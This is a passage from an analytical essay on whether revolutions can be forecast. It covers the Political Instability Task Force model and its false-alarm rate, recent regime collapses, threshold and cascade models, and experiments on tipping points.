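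Some of the regime's weaknesses could be seen before it fell. In *The improbable revolt*, a review of Kurzman's book, Guppy points out that the Shah's army and security organisation lacked the equipment to control crowds because they had never expected to need it. An inspector could have noticed this in any year of the 1970s. In October 1978 the American diplomat John Stempel said that ordinary Iranians were giving "serious coffee-house thought" to alternatives to the monarchy for the first time in twenty years, but Washington ignored him. Nobody could have predicted the date of the Shah's departure from his remark, but it was a good reason to doubt the Defense Intelligence Agency's forecast that the Shah would stay in power for another ten years.

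## Whether risk models can say when a regime will fall

Stempel's remark about coffee-house talk was a warning, but it gave no date. Kuran set a harder standard in 1995, saying that a model that successfully predicted when and where revolutions occur would refute his argument. Political scientists have since built statistical models that rank countries by their risk of political upheaval. Some identify the countries in danger fairly well but are of very little help in predicting the year.

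### Doubts about a general model

Charles Tilly thought that scholars could explain revolutions, but he did not expect anyone to build the model Kuran described. According to *Charles Tilly's Revolutionary Process Theory*, he denied in a 1993 book that revolutions have the same necessary and sufficient conditions everywhere, and compared them to traffic jams. Roadworks, rain or a broken-down lorry can each cause a jam. Someone who knows the roads can still predict which junction is likely to jam this month, but not on which morning.

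Tilly did find mechanisms that recur, such as the "dramatic demonstration that a previously formidable state is vulnerable" and the loss of state power when armies demobilise after a war. He also distinguished a revolutionary situation, in which rivals compete to be the rightful government, from a revolutionary outcome, in which power changes hands. Russia in 1905 had something close to a revolutionary situation, but power did not change hands, so a forecaster who saw that crisis coming could still have wrongly predicted that the Tsar would fall.

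The sociologist Alejandro Portes, who commented on the symposium papers, thought his colleagues had explained past revolutions persuasively but had done much worse at anticipating new ones. He pointed out that professional revolutionaries know that success is not inevitable. Trotsky, for example, had studied Vienna in 1848, where the monarchy was on the run but no political force was ready to take over.

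Goldstone was more hopeful. According to Chazel, Goldstone argued in 1995 that scholars could predict revolutions from three conditions occurring together: a state that is losing control of its resources and its subjects' obedience, elites who have turned away from the state and are fighting one another, and a large part of the population ready to protest. Chazel accepts that a country that acquires all three moves closer to revolution, but he thinks this is not enough for a forecast, mainly because nobody can be sure that people will mobilise. Of the three conditions, readiness to protest is also the one people have most reason to hide.

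Goldstone blamed the failure to foresee the revolutions of 1989 partly on a lack of cooperation between regional experts, who had the observations, and specialists on revolution, who would have known how to interpret them. He later worked in a team that drew on both kinds of expertise.

### Four variables and a two-year lead

According to the US Institute of Peace, for most of the period after the Second World War policymakers and intelligence agencies relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk. The experts' failure to predict major events led to attempts at statistical forecasting. The CIA funded a group of academics called the Political Instability Task Force.

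*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents the task force's model. The data cover countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003, about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). They include 141 episodes of instability, so an episode began in 1.9% of the country-years.

An episode could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a campaign of mass killing by the state, or an "adverse regime change". The last category covered the collapse of central authority, a large, rapid move from democracy towards dictatorship, and the overthrow of a government by radical revolutionaries, as in Iran in 1979.

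Because the episodes were rare, the team borrowed a method from medical research on uncommon illnesses. For each onset, they randomly chose three stable countries in the same region and compared all four using figures from two years earlier. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared the 1967 figures for that country and three stable African countries. This gave them 117 onsets and 351 stable cases, and they repeated the comparison with two more random sets of stable countries.

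They tested many variables and kept four:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the government discriminated severely against a minority

Regime type was the most important factor. The type most at risk of instability was a partial democracy with factionalism, where competitive elections choose the leader but polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. The odds of instability there were about 37 times those in a full autocracy, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 101. Full autocracies had the lowest risk, though the risk in full democracies was not significantly different.

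With these four variables, the model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. Factors that other scholars had emphasised, such as inequality, urbanisation, recession, public debt and demography, were not significant once the four were included.

This is awkward for Collins, whose account of state breakdown starts with an empty treasury, and for Goldstone, who had listed urbanisation and population growth among his general signs. They could reply that debt and population pressure do their damage slowly, by setting elites against one another, and that the factionalism variable measures the result. Goldstone and colleagues interpreted their strongest finding as evidence about relations among political elites, which Collins and Goldstone had always considered important.

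The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders consider low-level violence when they rate a country's factionalism. A model that uses factionalism to forecast conflict may therefore be using conflict to forecast conflict. The team responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

Their check does not address hindsight bias. Coders must judge whether political rivalry was uncompromising enough to count as factionalism, and those who know that a country later fell apart may be more likely to decide that it was. Codes assigned at the time would avoid this problem.

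### Eighteen hits and 233 false alarms

A model can do well on the data used to build it and badly on anything else. Goldstone and colleagues therefore imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and ranked nearly every country each year for the next ten years. For each forecast, the analyst estimated the weights from earlier years only and used two-year-old figures. The analyst left out countries already in an episode of instability and countries less than two years old.

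Between 1995 and 2004, 21 countries became unstable. The model had placed 18 of them in the fifth of countries with the highest risk, 14 of them in the highest tenth, and none in the two lowest fifths. This good result is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that political upheaval is unforeseeable.

The same fifth of the ranking also contained 233 country-years in which nothing happened, so about 7% of warnings were right. The main reason is that revolutions are rare at any given time, as Foran (1997) observed when he tried to use the history of Third World revolutions for prediction.

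Suppose that two of 160 countries erupt each year, and that a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will erupt and 80% of those that won't. On average it flags 1.6 of the two countries that erupt and 31.6 of the 158 that don't. So it flags about 33 countries a year, and on average fewer than two of them erupt.

| | Assumed numbers, one year | Goldstone and colleagues' test, 1995–2004 |
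|---|---|---|
| Countries or country-years ranked | 160 | 1,246 |
| Onsets | 2 | 21 |
| Flagged | 33.2 | 251 |
| Flagged, and an onset followed | 1.6 | 18 |
| Chance of an onset if flagged | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Chance of an onset if not flagged | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The model in the example would have to clear about 99% of the quiet countries, rather than 80%, before a flagged country was more likely than not to erupt. Identifying more of the countries that do erupt would make much less difference, because there are only two of them.

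Forecasting calm every time would have been right for 98% of the country-years in the test, compared with 81% for the model, but it would have missed every crisis. The percentage of correct forecasts is therefore a poor way to judge predictions of rare events.

The warnings can still be useful. About one in 14 was correct, so a government that could prevent a crisis by acting on a warning would gain on average if the crisis cost more than 14 times as much as the precaution. Sending more diplomats or stockpiling food might be cheap enough to be worthwhile, but evacuating an embassy probably would not be.

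### Why a ranking does not give a date

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In the test, it was about 11% a year for the highest-risk tenth of countries, which had 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years.

If that rate stayed the same, about 45% of such countries would become unstable within five years and about 70% within ten. Using a different method, Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of countries become unstable within five years of entering the top tenth, and nearly 70% within ten. The close match suggests that a country in its eighth year of high risk is about as likely to become unstable the following year as a country in its first, though two points are too few to prove it.

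An analyst who knew all this would still have to predict no onset each year, even for the countries at highest risk. After ten years, nearly a third of those countries would not have had one.

A model that detected an approaching crisis should become much more accurate as the date came closer. Accuracy improved only slightly when the team used data from one year before the onset instead of two, and it fell to 75% with data from four years before. The model seems to identify lasting weaknesses, which are nearly as visible four years ahead as one year ahead.

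One would expect this from the model's variables. Infant mortality and discrimination change slowly, and a variable with almost the same value in 1976, 1977 and 1978 cannot be used to distinguish 1978 from the other two years. A regime can change type quickly, but a country may then remain a partial democracy for many years. The model has no variable for the trigger, such as a bread shortage or a nervous soldier's shot.

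Kuran can therefore accept the whole result, which quantifies the differences in risk between countries that he already concedes. A critic could reply, using Goldstone's comparison with earthquake science, that Kuran's standard is too demanding. This is a fair defence of the models, but it does not weaken Kuran's claim about timing.

### The revolutions that the model leaves out

Goldstone and colleagues left out most of the revolutions Kuran wrote about in 1991. They did not count peaceful transitions to democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths, so their list of episodes omits the 1989 revolutions in Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The list includes Romania's revolution because it was violent, and it also includes the break-up of the Soviet Union.

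The team had a good reason to leave out transitions to democracy. Its sponsors wanted warning of disasters, and few governments regard Hungary's transition as a disaster. But if a model had rated Hungary safe in 1987, that rating would have counted as correct in 1989, even though the country's communist system gave way that year.

Those countries were repressive one-party states, which the model classes as full autocracies, the regime type with the lowest risk. Both the model and Kuran's theory may be right about them. Repression keeps people quiet in most years, so an autocracy's average risk is low. It also hides how many people would join a revolt, so the rare revolt that succeeds follows a period of apparent calm. The statistical finding cannot show which calm autocracies are close to collapse.

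### What happened to the model after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the task force's model over a longer period. They found that its predictive power varied a great deal. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same years Goldstone's team had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

The result may be partly luck, and the test was also easier than it looked. The imaginary analyst estimated the weights from earlier data, but the team had chosen the four variables after studying the whole period up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model put three of the other four in the highest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish much.

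Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, did not by themselves explain the later decline. They reported similar problems with a model of armed conflict and with a model of nonviolent uprisings that their co-author Erica Chenoweth had built with Jay Ulfelder, a member of Goldstone's team. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

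If they are right, forecasters could go wrong even if everyone answered surveys honestly, because the conditions that made crises likely in the 1990s may not be the ones that do so twenty years later.

According to slides from the consultancy Parus Analytics, the task force's two-year forecasts were roughly 80% accurate, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, did about as well. The 80% is a measure called AUC, which means that if one picks at random a country that became unstable and one that did not, the model gives the unstable one the higher risk about 80 times in 100. AUC measures only ranking, so a model could score 80% while giving every country a risk far too high or far too low, and without ever putting any country's risk above 10%.

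In a well-known 2010 forecast, the researcher Peter Turchin predicted that 2020 would be a year of extreme instability in the United States. DeFranco reports that Turchin relied partly on a pattern of surges in unrest about every 50 years, the last around 1970. The protests after a Minnesota police officer killed George Floyd made the forecast look very good.

However, Turchin had forecast unrest, and the American government did not fall. A country as large as the United States has serious unrest in most decades, and a 50-year cycle gives a historian only a few repetitions to study. Turchin also helped write the study that judged his forecast a success. His record is better than that of forecasters who named no year, but it is a single forecast of an event less drastic than the revolutions Kuran had in mind.

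### Surprises since 2011

Kuran also forecast in 1991 that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. The Arab uprisings are the best evidence for this forecast. On 25 January 2011, as protests began in Cairo, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the US government considered Egypt's stable. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later. Clinton may have been more worried than she sounded, since a foreign minister has good reason not to predict publicly that an allied government will fall.

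Kuran wrote about the protests in Project Syndicate on 2 February, when Tunisia's president had fled and Mubarak was still in office. He traced them to Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian vendor who had set himself on fire. He concluded that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever there is repression, a claim so cautious that no later event could easily have disproved it.

Afterwards, social scientists said that the uprisings fitted what they already knew. According to *Revolutions*, a review of the field, earlier research had found that revolutions are more likely when a state is under outside strain, when it excludes potential opponents instead of winning them over, and when a broad coalition forms against it. In Egypt and Tunisia, the forces meant to suppress the protests refused to do so.

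These findings may well be correct, but most regimes that exclude their opponents and come under strain survive in any given year. The same review notes that the few remaining monarchies have been more stable than secular dictatorships. This would have surprised the early scholars of revolution, who studied the fall of kings.

Three governments that have fallen since then test the forecast in different ways. In Bangladesh, protests over quotas for government jobs grew until Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August 2024, seven months after she had won another election. The speed of her fall fits Kuran's account, but the discontent was not very well hidden, because the main opposition party had held large rallies and boycotted that election. Anyone could see that many Bangladeshis wanted her gone, but not that a dispute about civil service jobs would bring her down that summer.

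In Syria, rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. The Arab League had readmitted his government the year before, which suggests his neighbours expected him to last, though states often deal with rulers they think are weak. The task force's model would have given no warning, because it does not rank countries already at war.

Syria is also a problem for Kuran's decision to set aside long civil wars on the grounds that their conflict emerges gradually. The war had been visible for 13 years, yet its end was a surprise. If soldiers will fight only when they expect the others to, their army can collapse much as support for a regime does.

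Nepal is the hardest of the three cases for Kuran's argument. In September 2025, young people protested against corruption and a ban on social media. The police shot some of them on 8 September, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Nepal had competitive elections and newspapers that criticised the government, so people had much less need to hide their opinions than East Germans did. If Oli's fall was a surprise, preference falsification probably had little to do with it. His fall may also not have been a revolution by Kuran's definition, because it replaced a government but not necessarily the social order.

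These cases support Kuran's forecast better than they support his explanation of it, because rare events surprise people even when nobody has hidden anything.

A list of surprises, like Kuran's, also cannot show how common surprise is. A better test would be to take every government that fell after 2011 and check what forecasters had said about it a year before.

### Revolts that people expected and that never came

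Such a test would still leave out the times people expected a revolution and were wrong. Those cases are also needed to judge whether people can foresee revolutions.

Failed forecasts of a regime's fall are easy to forget because historians rarely write about revolutions that did not happen. In 1992 the journalist Andres Oppenheimer published *Castro's Final Hour*, but Fidel Castro governed Cuba until he fell ill in 2006. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the Communist Party would fall within about ten years, but it did not.

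Forecasts like these bear on Kuran's argument in a way that the failures to foresee the revolutions of 1789 and 1979 do not. If people had often predicted revolts that never came, their rare successes might be luck, which would support Kuran's view that outsiders cannot tell how close a society is to its tipping point. His argument would be in serious doubt if predicted revolts usually came within a few years, even if many other revolutions came as a surprise.

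In the 1995–2004 test, the task force's model gave 251 warnings, and a crisis followed 18 of them. A crisis also followed in 3 of the 995 cases in which it gave no warning. The risk of a crisis was therefore about 24 times higher after a warning. To build a comparable record for diplomats, journalists and scholars, someone would have to collect all their forecasts, including the vague ones, before the outcomes were known.

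Even a complete record of forecasts would be difficult to interpret. A government that hears it is in danger may replace an unpopular minister, raise wages or arrest the organisers, and so prevent the revolt that was forecast. Or the forecaster may have judged correctly that the society was close to revolt, but no event set it off.

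## Whether threshold models make outcomes unpredictable

Statistical models of instability cannot predict dates partly because they have no variable for how people react when they see others protest. Threshold models describe that reaction. Taking it into account would not make forecasting as hopeless as Granovetter's example of two crowds suggests. In his example, one person decides whether a hundred people riot. Part of this unpredictability comes from a simplification in his model, and much of it disappears if people behave a little less consistently than his rioters do.

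### Groups from the same population

Granovetter chose the thresholds in his two crowds by hand. He also considered a more natural case, in which thresholds follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and few at the extremes. If the average person in a large population joins once 25% of the others have, whether a protest spreads depends on how much thresholds vary. If nearly everyone's threshold is close to 25%, nobody goes first. If thresholds vary enormously, many people will hold out whatever the others do.

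Between these extremes, a small change in the spread of thresholds can change the outcome completely. Under Granovetter's rule, r(t+1) = F[r(t)], if the average threshold is 25% and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 12 percentage points, about 2% of people start the protest and it stops growing at about 4%. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is 13 points, the protest grows until almost everyone has joined.

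A pollster who got accurate answers from 1,000 people could tell these populations apart, because the sampling error in the measured spread would be only about 0.3 points. But people who hide their thresholds or do not know them will not give accurate answers.

The outcome jumps at a standard deviation of about 12.2, and near that point it also depends on who happens to be in the group. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 people at random from a population with this spread. In a quarter of the groups nearly everyone took part, and in the rest the protest failed. Average participation was 25%, with a standard deviation of 42 points between groups. Someone who knew the population perfectly, but not who was in each group, could have said only that each group had about a one in four chance of a mass protest.

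### Adding chance to individual decisions

Granovetter's rioters are perfectly consistent. A person with a threshold of 25% never joins at 24% and always joins at 25%. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that took part in the previous round, and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. If m is very large, people behave as Granovetter assumed. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used m = 0.2, and sometimes m = 0.1, which makes behaviour more random. The formula gives these chances of taking part:

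| Participation in the previous round | m = 0.2 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points below the person's threshold | 0.7% | 8% |
| 10 points below | 12% | 27% |
| Equal to the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points above | 88% | 73% |
| 25 points above | 99.3% | 92% |

They also let people drop out. If no one could leave, people would keep joining by chance, and every group would reach full participation if the simulation ran long enough.

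Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness, surprisingly, made groups easier to predict. In the groups drawn from the bell curve, with m = 0.2, participation rose to 100% and the differences between groups fell almost to zero within 25 rounds.

They then checked whether the groups converged because people acted at random or because the formula makes the probability rise gradually. They restored the sharp threshold but gave everyone a 3% chance of doing the opposite of what it required. The groups still converged, so the random departures were responsible.

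The formula is mathematically equivalent to letting each person's threshold move up and down at random from round to round, which makes the result easier to understand. With m = 0.2, this movement has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combined with the 12.2-point spread already present among people's thresholds, it gives an effective spread of about 15 points, well beyond the level at which protests in this population stop stalling. Randomness therefore makes these groups predictable by moving them away from the critical point.

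Results were less striking for Granovetter's evenly spaced thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko removed one threshold at random, so a cascade among consistent people stopped at the gap. After 200 rounds the standard deviation between groups was 31 points. When they added randomness, more groups ended up near the average, but the average was only a modestly better predictor of any one group's outcome.

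Group size also matters. In the next set of simulations, thresholds were percentages of the group, so a person with a threshold of 25% waited for 25 others in a group of 100 and for 250 in a group of 1,000.

| Group size | Average participation, fixed thresholds | Standard deviation between groups, fixed thresholds | Standard deviation between groups, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | about 27 points | 21 points after 100 rounds |
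| 100 | 25% | 42 points | near 0 within 25 rounds |
| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | 0 within 10 rounds |

In a group of ten, who happens to be present matters a great deal, and few people might act out of character at the right moment, while a large group has many who might. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that organisers of a small group need to make sure the boldest members turn up, whereas organisers of a large group should build enthusiasm and be patient.

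These are simulations, but there is some evidence that real groups behave in the same way. In Mäs and Helbing's laboratory experiments (*Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, 2020), a rule without randomness matched 96% of individual choices but failed to predict what the groups did. Adding random departures to the rule made its predictions of group behavior much better.

### Cascades that nobody was disposed to start

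Macy and Evtushenko call it "spontaneous instigation" when a cascade begins although nobody in the group was disposed to go first.

Suppose that each of 100 people will join a protest once ten others have. With fixed thresholds, nobody ever joins. With m = 0.2, each person has a 12% chance of protesting when nobody else is, so about 12 people protest in the first round, which exceeds everyone's threshold. About 60 people protest in the next round, and practically all of them in the round after that.

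Such a group has no radicals for an observer to find beforehand, but a historian would probably decide afterward that the people who happened to act first had been radicals all along.

Macy and Evtushenko repeated the simulation for averages and standard deviations from 0 to 99 and found that randomness makes outcomes unpredictable in groups where, with fixed thresholds, a cascade would reliably fail because too few people are willing to start it. With randomness, some of these cascades succeed and others fail, depending mostly on who is in the group. Randomness therefore moves the critical point, but outcomes near the new one are no easier to predict.

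Randomness never caused a cascade to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko therefore suggest that a protest that fails unexpectedly probably does so because the wrong people were there, and one that succeeds unexpectedly probably does so because somebody acted out of character. They say that spontaneous instigation may explain surprises such as the Arab uprisings and the Soviet collapse, but they do not test this with evidence from either case.

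The argument depends on how randomly people act. A 12% chance in every round of protesting alone is plausible for someone deciding whether to leave a dull lecture, but much less so for someone facing soldiers. If m is 1, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and a group of 100 would wait an average of about 220 rounds for the first person to act, who would probably be alone. Macy and Evtushenko describe m = 0.2 as a small amount of randomness because the average chance of acting against one's threshold is only 3%. But that 3% is averaged over every possible gap between participation and threshold, and most of those gaps are too wide for anyone to be in doubt about whether to act.

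If people's behaviour is random enough, Kuran's claim that growing discontent cannot start a revolution needs qualifying. Discontent lowers people's thresholds, and once those are low enough, ordinary unpredictable behaviour can set off a revolution. Macy and Evtushenko found that when interest in protesting was weak, randomness made outcomes depend more on how strong that interest was. A forecaster could then learn something from the general level of discontent, if people admitted to it.

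### What a forecaster would still have to know

The weaker of the two arguments Kuran might be making is that a trivial difference between two societies can lead one to revolt and leave the other quiet. Granovetter's crowds illustrate this, but they are much smaller than a country, so the example may not apply to countries.

Suppose the population with a standard deviation of 13 points has a million people who can all see one another. The cascade is weakest when about 5.5% of them have joined. At that point, turnout already meets the thresholds of about 6.7%, so the cascade has roughly 12,000 more people than it needs to continue, and the presence or absence of any one person would make no difference. Across many such countries drawn at random from the same larger population, that surplus would typically vary by about 250.

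But a forecaster still has to know whether the standard deviation of thresholds is 12 or 13. For Kuran, the main obstacle is that people hide their thresholds, and making their behaviour slightly random does not reveal them. Macy and Evtushenko know the distribution of thresholds because they created it. They explicitly do not claim that collective behaviour is predictable.

They also predict an outcome but not a date. Their simulations run in rounds, and in each round everyone looks at the previous turnout and decides again. A round has no set length. If it is an hour, the groups of 100 that took 25 rounds to converge needed about a day. If it is a week, as it might have been for people deciding each Monday whether to demonstrate in Leipzig, they needed nearly six months. The simulations also don't cover when people start to consider protesting.

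A large population can also make a calm society more stable. One of Kuran's examples has a tipping point of 0.2, which would be 200,000 people in a population of a million. If each citizen independently had a 3% chance of protesting on a given day, about 30,000 would turn out, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than about 350. Chance variation alone would almost never bring turnout to the tipping point.

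Because individual randomness cancels out in a crowd, only a shock that affects many people at once, such as a rumour, a shooting or an order to the police, could push such a society past its tipping point. Kuran's argument about triggers is about shocks of this kind, so Macy and Evtushenko's results barely affect it.

Individual chance can still matter in a large country, because a protest can start among a few dozen people in one factory or square and spread from there. This requires people to respond mainly to those near them.

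### How far people can see

In Kuran's model, every citizen responds to an estimate of the opposition in the whole country. The political scientists Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik used simulations to examine what happens if people know about only part of the country, which they call a person's "zone of knowledge".

The Brookings Institution describes an early version called Tippy. Half of its simulated people start in each of two states, and a tip occurs when all of them end up in the same state. Lustick and Miodownik varied how far each person could see others, and cascades became more common as this distance increased. They concluded that much of the theoretical work substantially over-predicts cascades, because it had assumed that nobody's view was limited.

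Lustick and Miodownik later built a simulation to test Kuran's theory. It places citizens on a grid whose edges join up, so nobody lives on a border, and sorts them into nine classes. Citizens differ in how inclined they are to express opposition and in how much they know about everyone else. Kuran had not specified all of this, so Lustick and Miodownik filled in the missing details themselves. With these additions, the simulation reproduced the historical pattern, in which cascades are rare but sweep through society when they happen.

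What the simulated citizens knew strongly affected the chance of a cascade. Differences in how far the "early followers" could see mattered considerably more than the influence of the people who went first. Historians tend to write about the people who went first, such as the fruit vendor in Tunisia, but by this account they should pay more attention to those who joined next and what they could see.

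Suppose a woman will join a protest once 10% of the people she can see are protesting. If she sees only eight neighbours, one protester is enough. If she can see a town of 1,000 people, she waits for 100. A narrow view can therefore make it easier for a protest to start, but it can also stop the protest from spreading, because people on the other side of town do not know about it.

The simulation supports Kuran's theory, but not strongly. Lustick and Miodownik showed that his mechanism can produce rare, sweeping cascades, but they did not show that it produced those of 1989.

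Other simulations suggest which countries are most exposed to cascades. Makowsky and Rubin (2013), in *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, found that people falsified their preferences more when authority was more centralised and less when their social networks reached further. Cascades were larger in centralised societies, especially where networks were wide. Rubin (2014), in *Centralized Institutions and Cascades*, argues that sweeping cascades are more likely where one authority can impose several kinds of punishment at once, such as economic, legal and religious ones. Small shocks don't set off cascades there, because few people will risk so many penalties.

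This fits the Political Instability Task Force's finding that full autocracies are the safest regimes in an average year. It would help a forecaster say where a cascade might happen, but not when. *The Power of Commitment in Cooperative Social Action*, another simulation study, agrees with Kuran that social conditions can make protest possible but are little help in predicting when people will show their discontent.

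### People who are unsure how strong the government is

Models of revolt in which one society can have several equilibria, such as Kuran's, are indeterminate partly because they make another simplifying assumption, that people know how many protesters it takes to bring down the government.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, describes a result by economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Suppose people want to join a revolt only if it will succeed, and it will succeed only if enough of them join. If everyone knows exactly how many are needed, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does. Morris and Shin instead gave each person a separate, slightly inaccurate impression of the number needed. If these impressions are accurate enough, only one equilibrium remains, in which people join if the government seems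 weak enough to them. A forecaster who knew the government's real strength could then work out what would happen.

Here too, a little imperfection in individuals makes the group more predictable, though not in every model. Bueno de Mesquita's own model, in which people know how many protesters are needed but are unsure how much others dislike the government, has more than one equilibrium.

In that model, joining a revolt costs k. A citizen who dislikes the government by an amount θ values its fall at θ, but gets a share γ of that value only by having taken part. It makes sense to join if

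q × γ × θ > k

where q is the chance that the revolt succeeds. If γ is 0.5 and k is 2, someone with θ = 10 will join if the chance of success is above 40%, and someone with θ = 20 if it is above 20%. In one equilibrium, conditions such as economic hardship, which make people dislike the government, therefore raise the expected turnout. But if everyone expects nobody to join, q is zero, and no amount of hardship will bring anyone out.

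Bueno de Mesquita points out that structural theories are difficult to test when a country could be in more than one equilibrium. Hardship might matter a great deal in Iran and not at all in Turkey, because only Iranians had come to expect one another to act. A forecaster would need to know which equilibrium a country was in, and there may be no sign of this while the country is calm.

### Revolts that moderates begin

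Everyone in Kuran's 1989 model must claim to support either the government or the opposition. In *The dynamics of revolutions*, Michaeli and Spiro (2017) object that in any model of this kind the government's most extreme opponents rebel first. But they point out that moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the Egyptian protests of 2011, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, who were most hostile to Mubarak's rule, joined last. Moderates or members of the ruling party also began many of the revolts against communism in Eastern Europe.

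In their model people can choose how far to dissent. A citizen whose real opinion is t, and whose government holds position R, chooses the public stance s that minimises

|s − t|^α + K|s − R|^β

The left-hand term is the discomfort of misstating one's opinion, and the right-hand term is the punishment for dissent. K is the government's strength, which falls as more people dissent or dissent more strongly. The exponents α and β determine whether a small departure brings nearly as much discomfort or punishment as a large one.

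Moderates can speak out before extremists if, for example, α is 0.5 and β is 1, so that even slight pretence is unpleasant but punishment rises in proportion to dissent. A moderate whose opinion is 0.16 away from the government's loses 0.4 by staying silent and 0.16K by speaking honestly. An extremist whose opinion is 1 away loses 1 by staying silent and K by speaking honestly. With these exponents, nobody gains by expressing an opinion between the government's and their own. If K is 3, both stay silent. If K falls to 2, the moderate speaks out, because 0.32 is less than 0.4, but the extremist does not. The extremist joins only if the moderates' dissent then weakens the government until K is below 1.

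A popular reform can have the same effect. Suppose K is 2 and a citizen's opinion is 0.36 away from the government's. He loses 0.6 by staying silent and 0.72 by being honest, so he stays silent. If the government moves 0.15 towards him, he loses about 0.46 by staying silent and 0.42 by being honest, so he starts to criticise the government even though he now likes it better. Michaeli and Spiro suggest that perestroika, Gorbachev's reform programme, could have set off a revolt in this way. In a two-sided model, a popular reform can only help the government.

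They distinguish three patterns:

| Who begins, and how | Discomfort of misstating one's opinion | Punishment | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremists, who dissent strongly at once | Small for a slight misstatement, then rises steeply | Almost as heavy for slight dissent as for strong dissent | Iran 1978–79, Mexico 1911–13 |
| Moderates, who dissent mildly | Considerable even for a slight misstatement | Light for slight dissent, heavy for strong dissent | Egypt 2011, much of Eastern Europe 1989–91 |
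| Extremists, who dissent mildly and then more strongly | Small for a slight misstatement, then rises steeply | Light for slight dissent, heavy for strong dissent | Beijing 1989, South Korea 1960 |

Iran is a doubtful example of the pattern in the top row, because liberals had begun to organise in 1977, before the mass protests. The two-sided model also leaves out people who attack a government from opposite directions. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev was weakened both by hardline communists who complained that his reforms went too far and by Boris Yeltsin and others who complained that they did not go far enough.

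Moderates may also matter more because others learn more from seeing them protest. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann made this point in a 1994 model of protest. The most extreme opponents will protest whatever they know about the government, so others learn nothing new from seeing them in the street. Moderates protest only if they have reason to, so a crowd of them gives others new information. Forecasters would likewise learn little from watching the opposition's best-known radicals, who in Egypt were among the last to join the revolt.

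## Whether hidden thresholds can be measured and published

If people's thresholds are merely hidden, anyone who could measure them should be able to tell which calm societies are close to revolt. In 1989 Kuran partly shared this hope. He thought there were few data on hidden preferences because nobody wants to collect data until a theory shows how to use them. Experimenters don't need to measure preferences, because they can create ones they know exactly by paying people more for one choice than for another.

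### Blue and green

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", nearly all with 20 members. In each period a computer paired the members at random, and each member chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm in every society. After that, each person had a chance of switching to a preference for green in every period, until everyone preferred it. The students knew this would happen, and at what rate.

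Two people who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society were choosing the other colour. Whoever chose green first therefore paid the most, so each person had a reason to wait for the others, even when everyone would have been better off with green.

Let b be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the society choosing green. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green has a chance of 1 − q of meeting a person who chose blue, and then pays p(1 − q), so the expected loss is p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue it is pq². A person who prefers green therefore does better by choosing it once

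q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

This is the tipping point that Andreoni and colleagues used. By changing b and p they could set it at 43%, 30% or 23%.

If everyone waited for the tipping point, no society would ever reach it. Some people move earlier because they think their example will bring the change forward. If a person expects to bring it forward by γ periods, their threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p. The researchers assumed that γ follows a bell curve and estimated from the results that its average was 1.73 and its standard deviation 1.91. With those figures, just over half of the people who prefer green would be willing to go first when the tipping point is 30%, but only about 1% would when it is 43%, so in most societies of 20 with the higher tipping point, nobody would start.

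Their simulations implied that societies would nearly always change if the tipping point was below 35% and would hardly ever do so if it was much higher. Six societies took part in each version of the experiment:

| Version | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
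| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Members vote in a poll on which colour they prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Members receive public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to adopt the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

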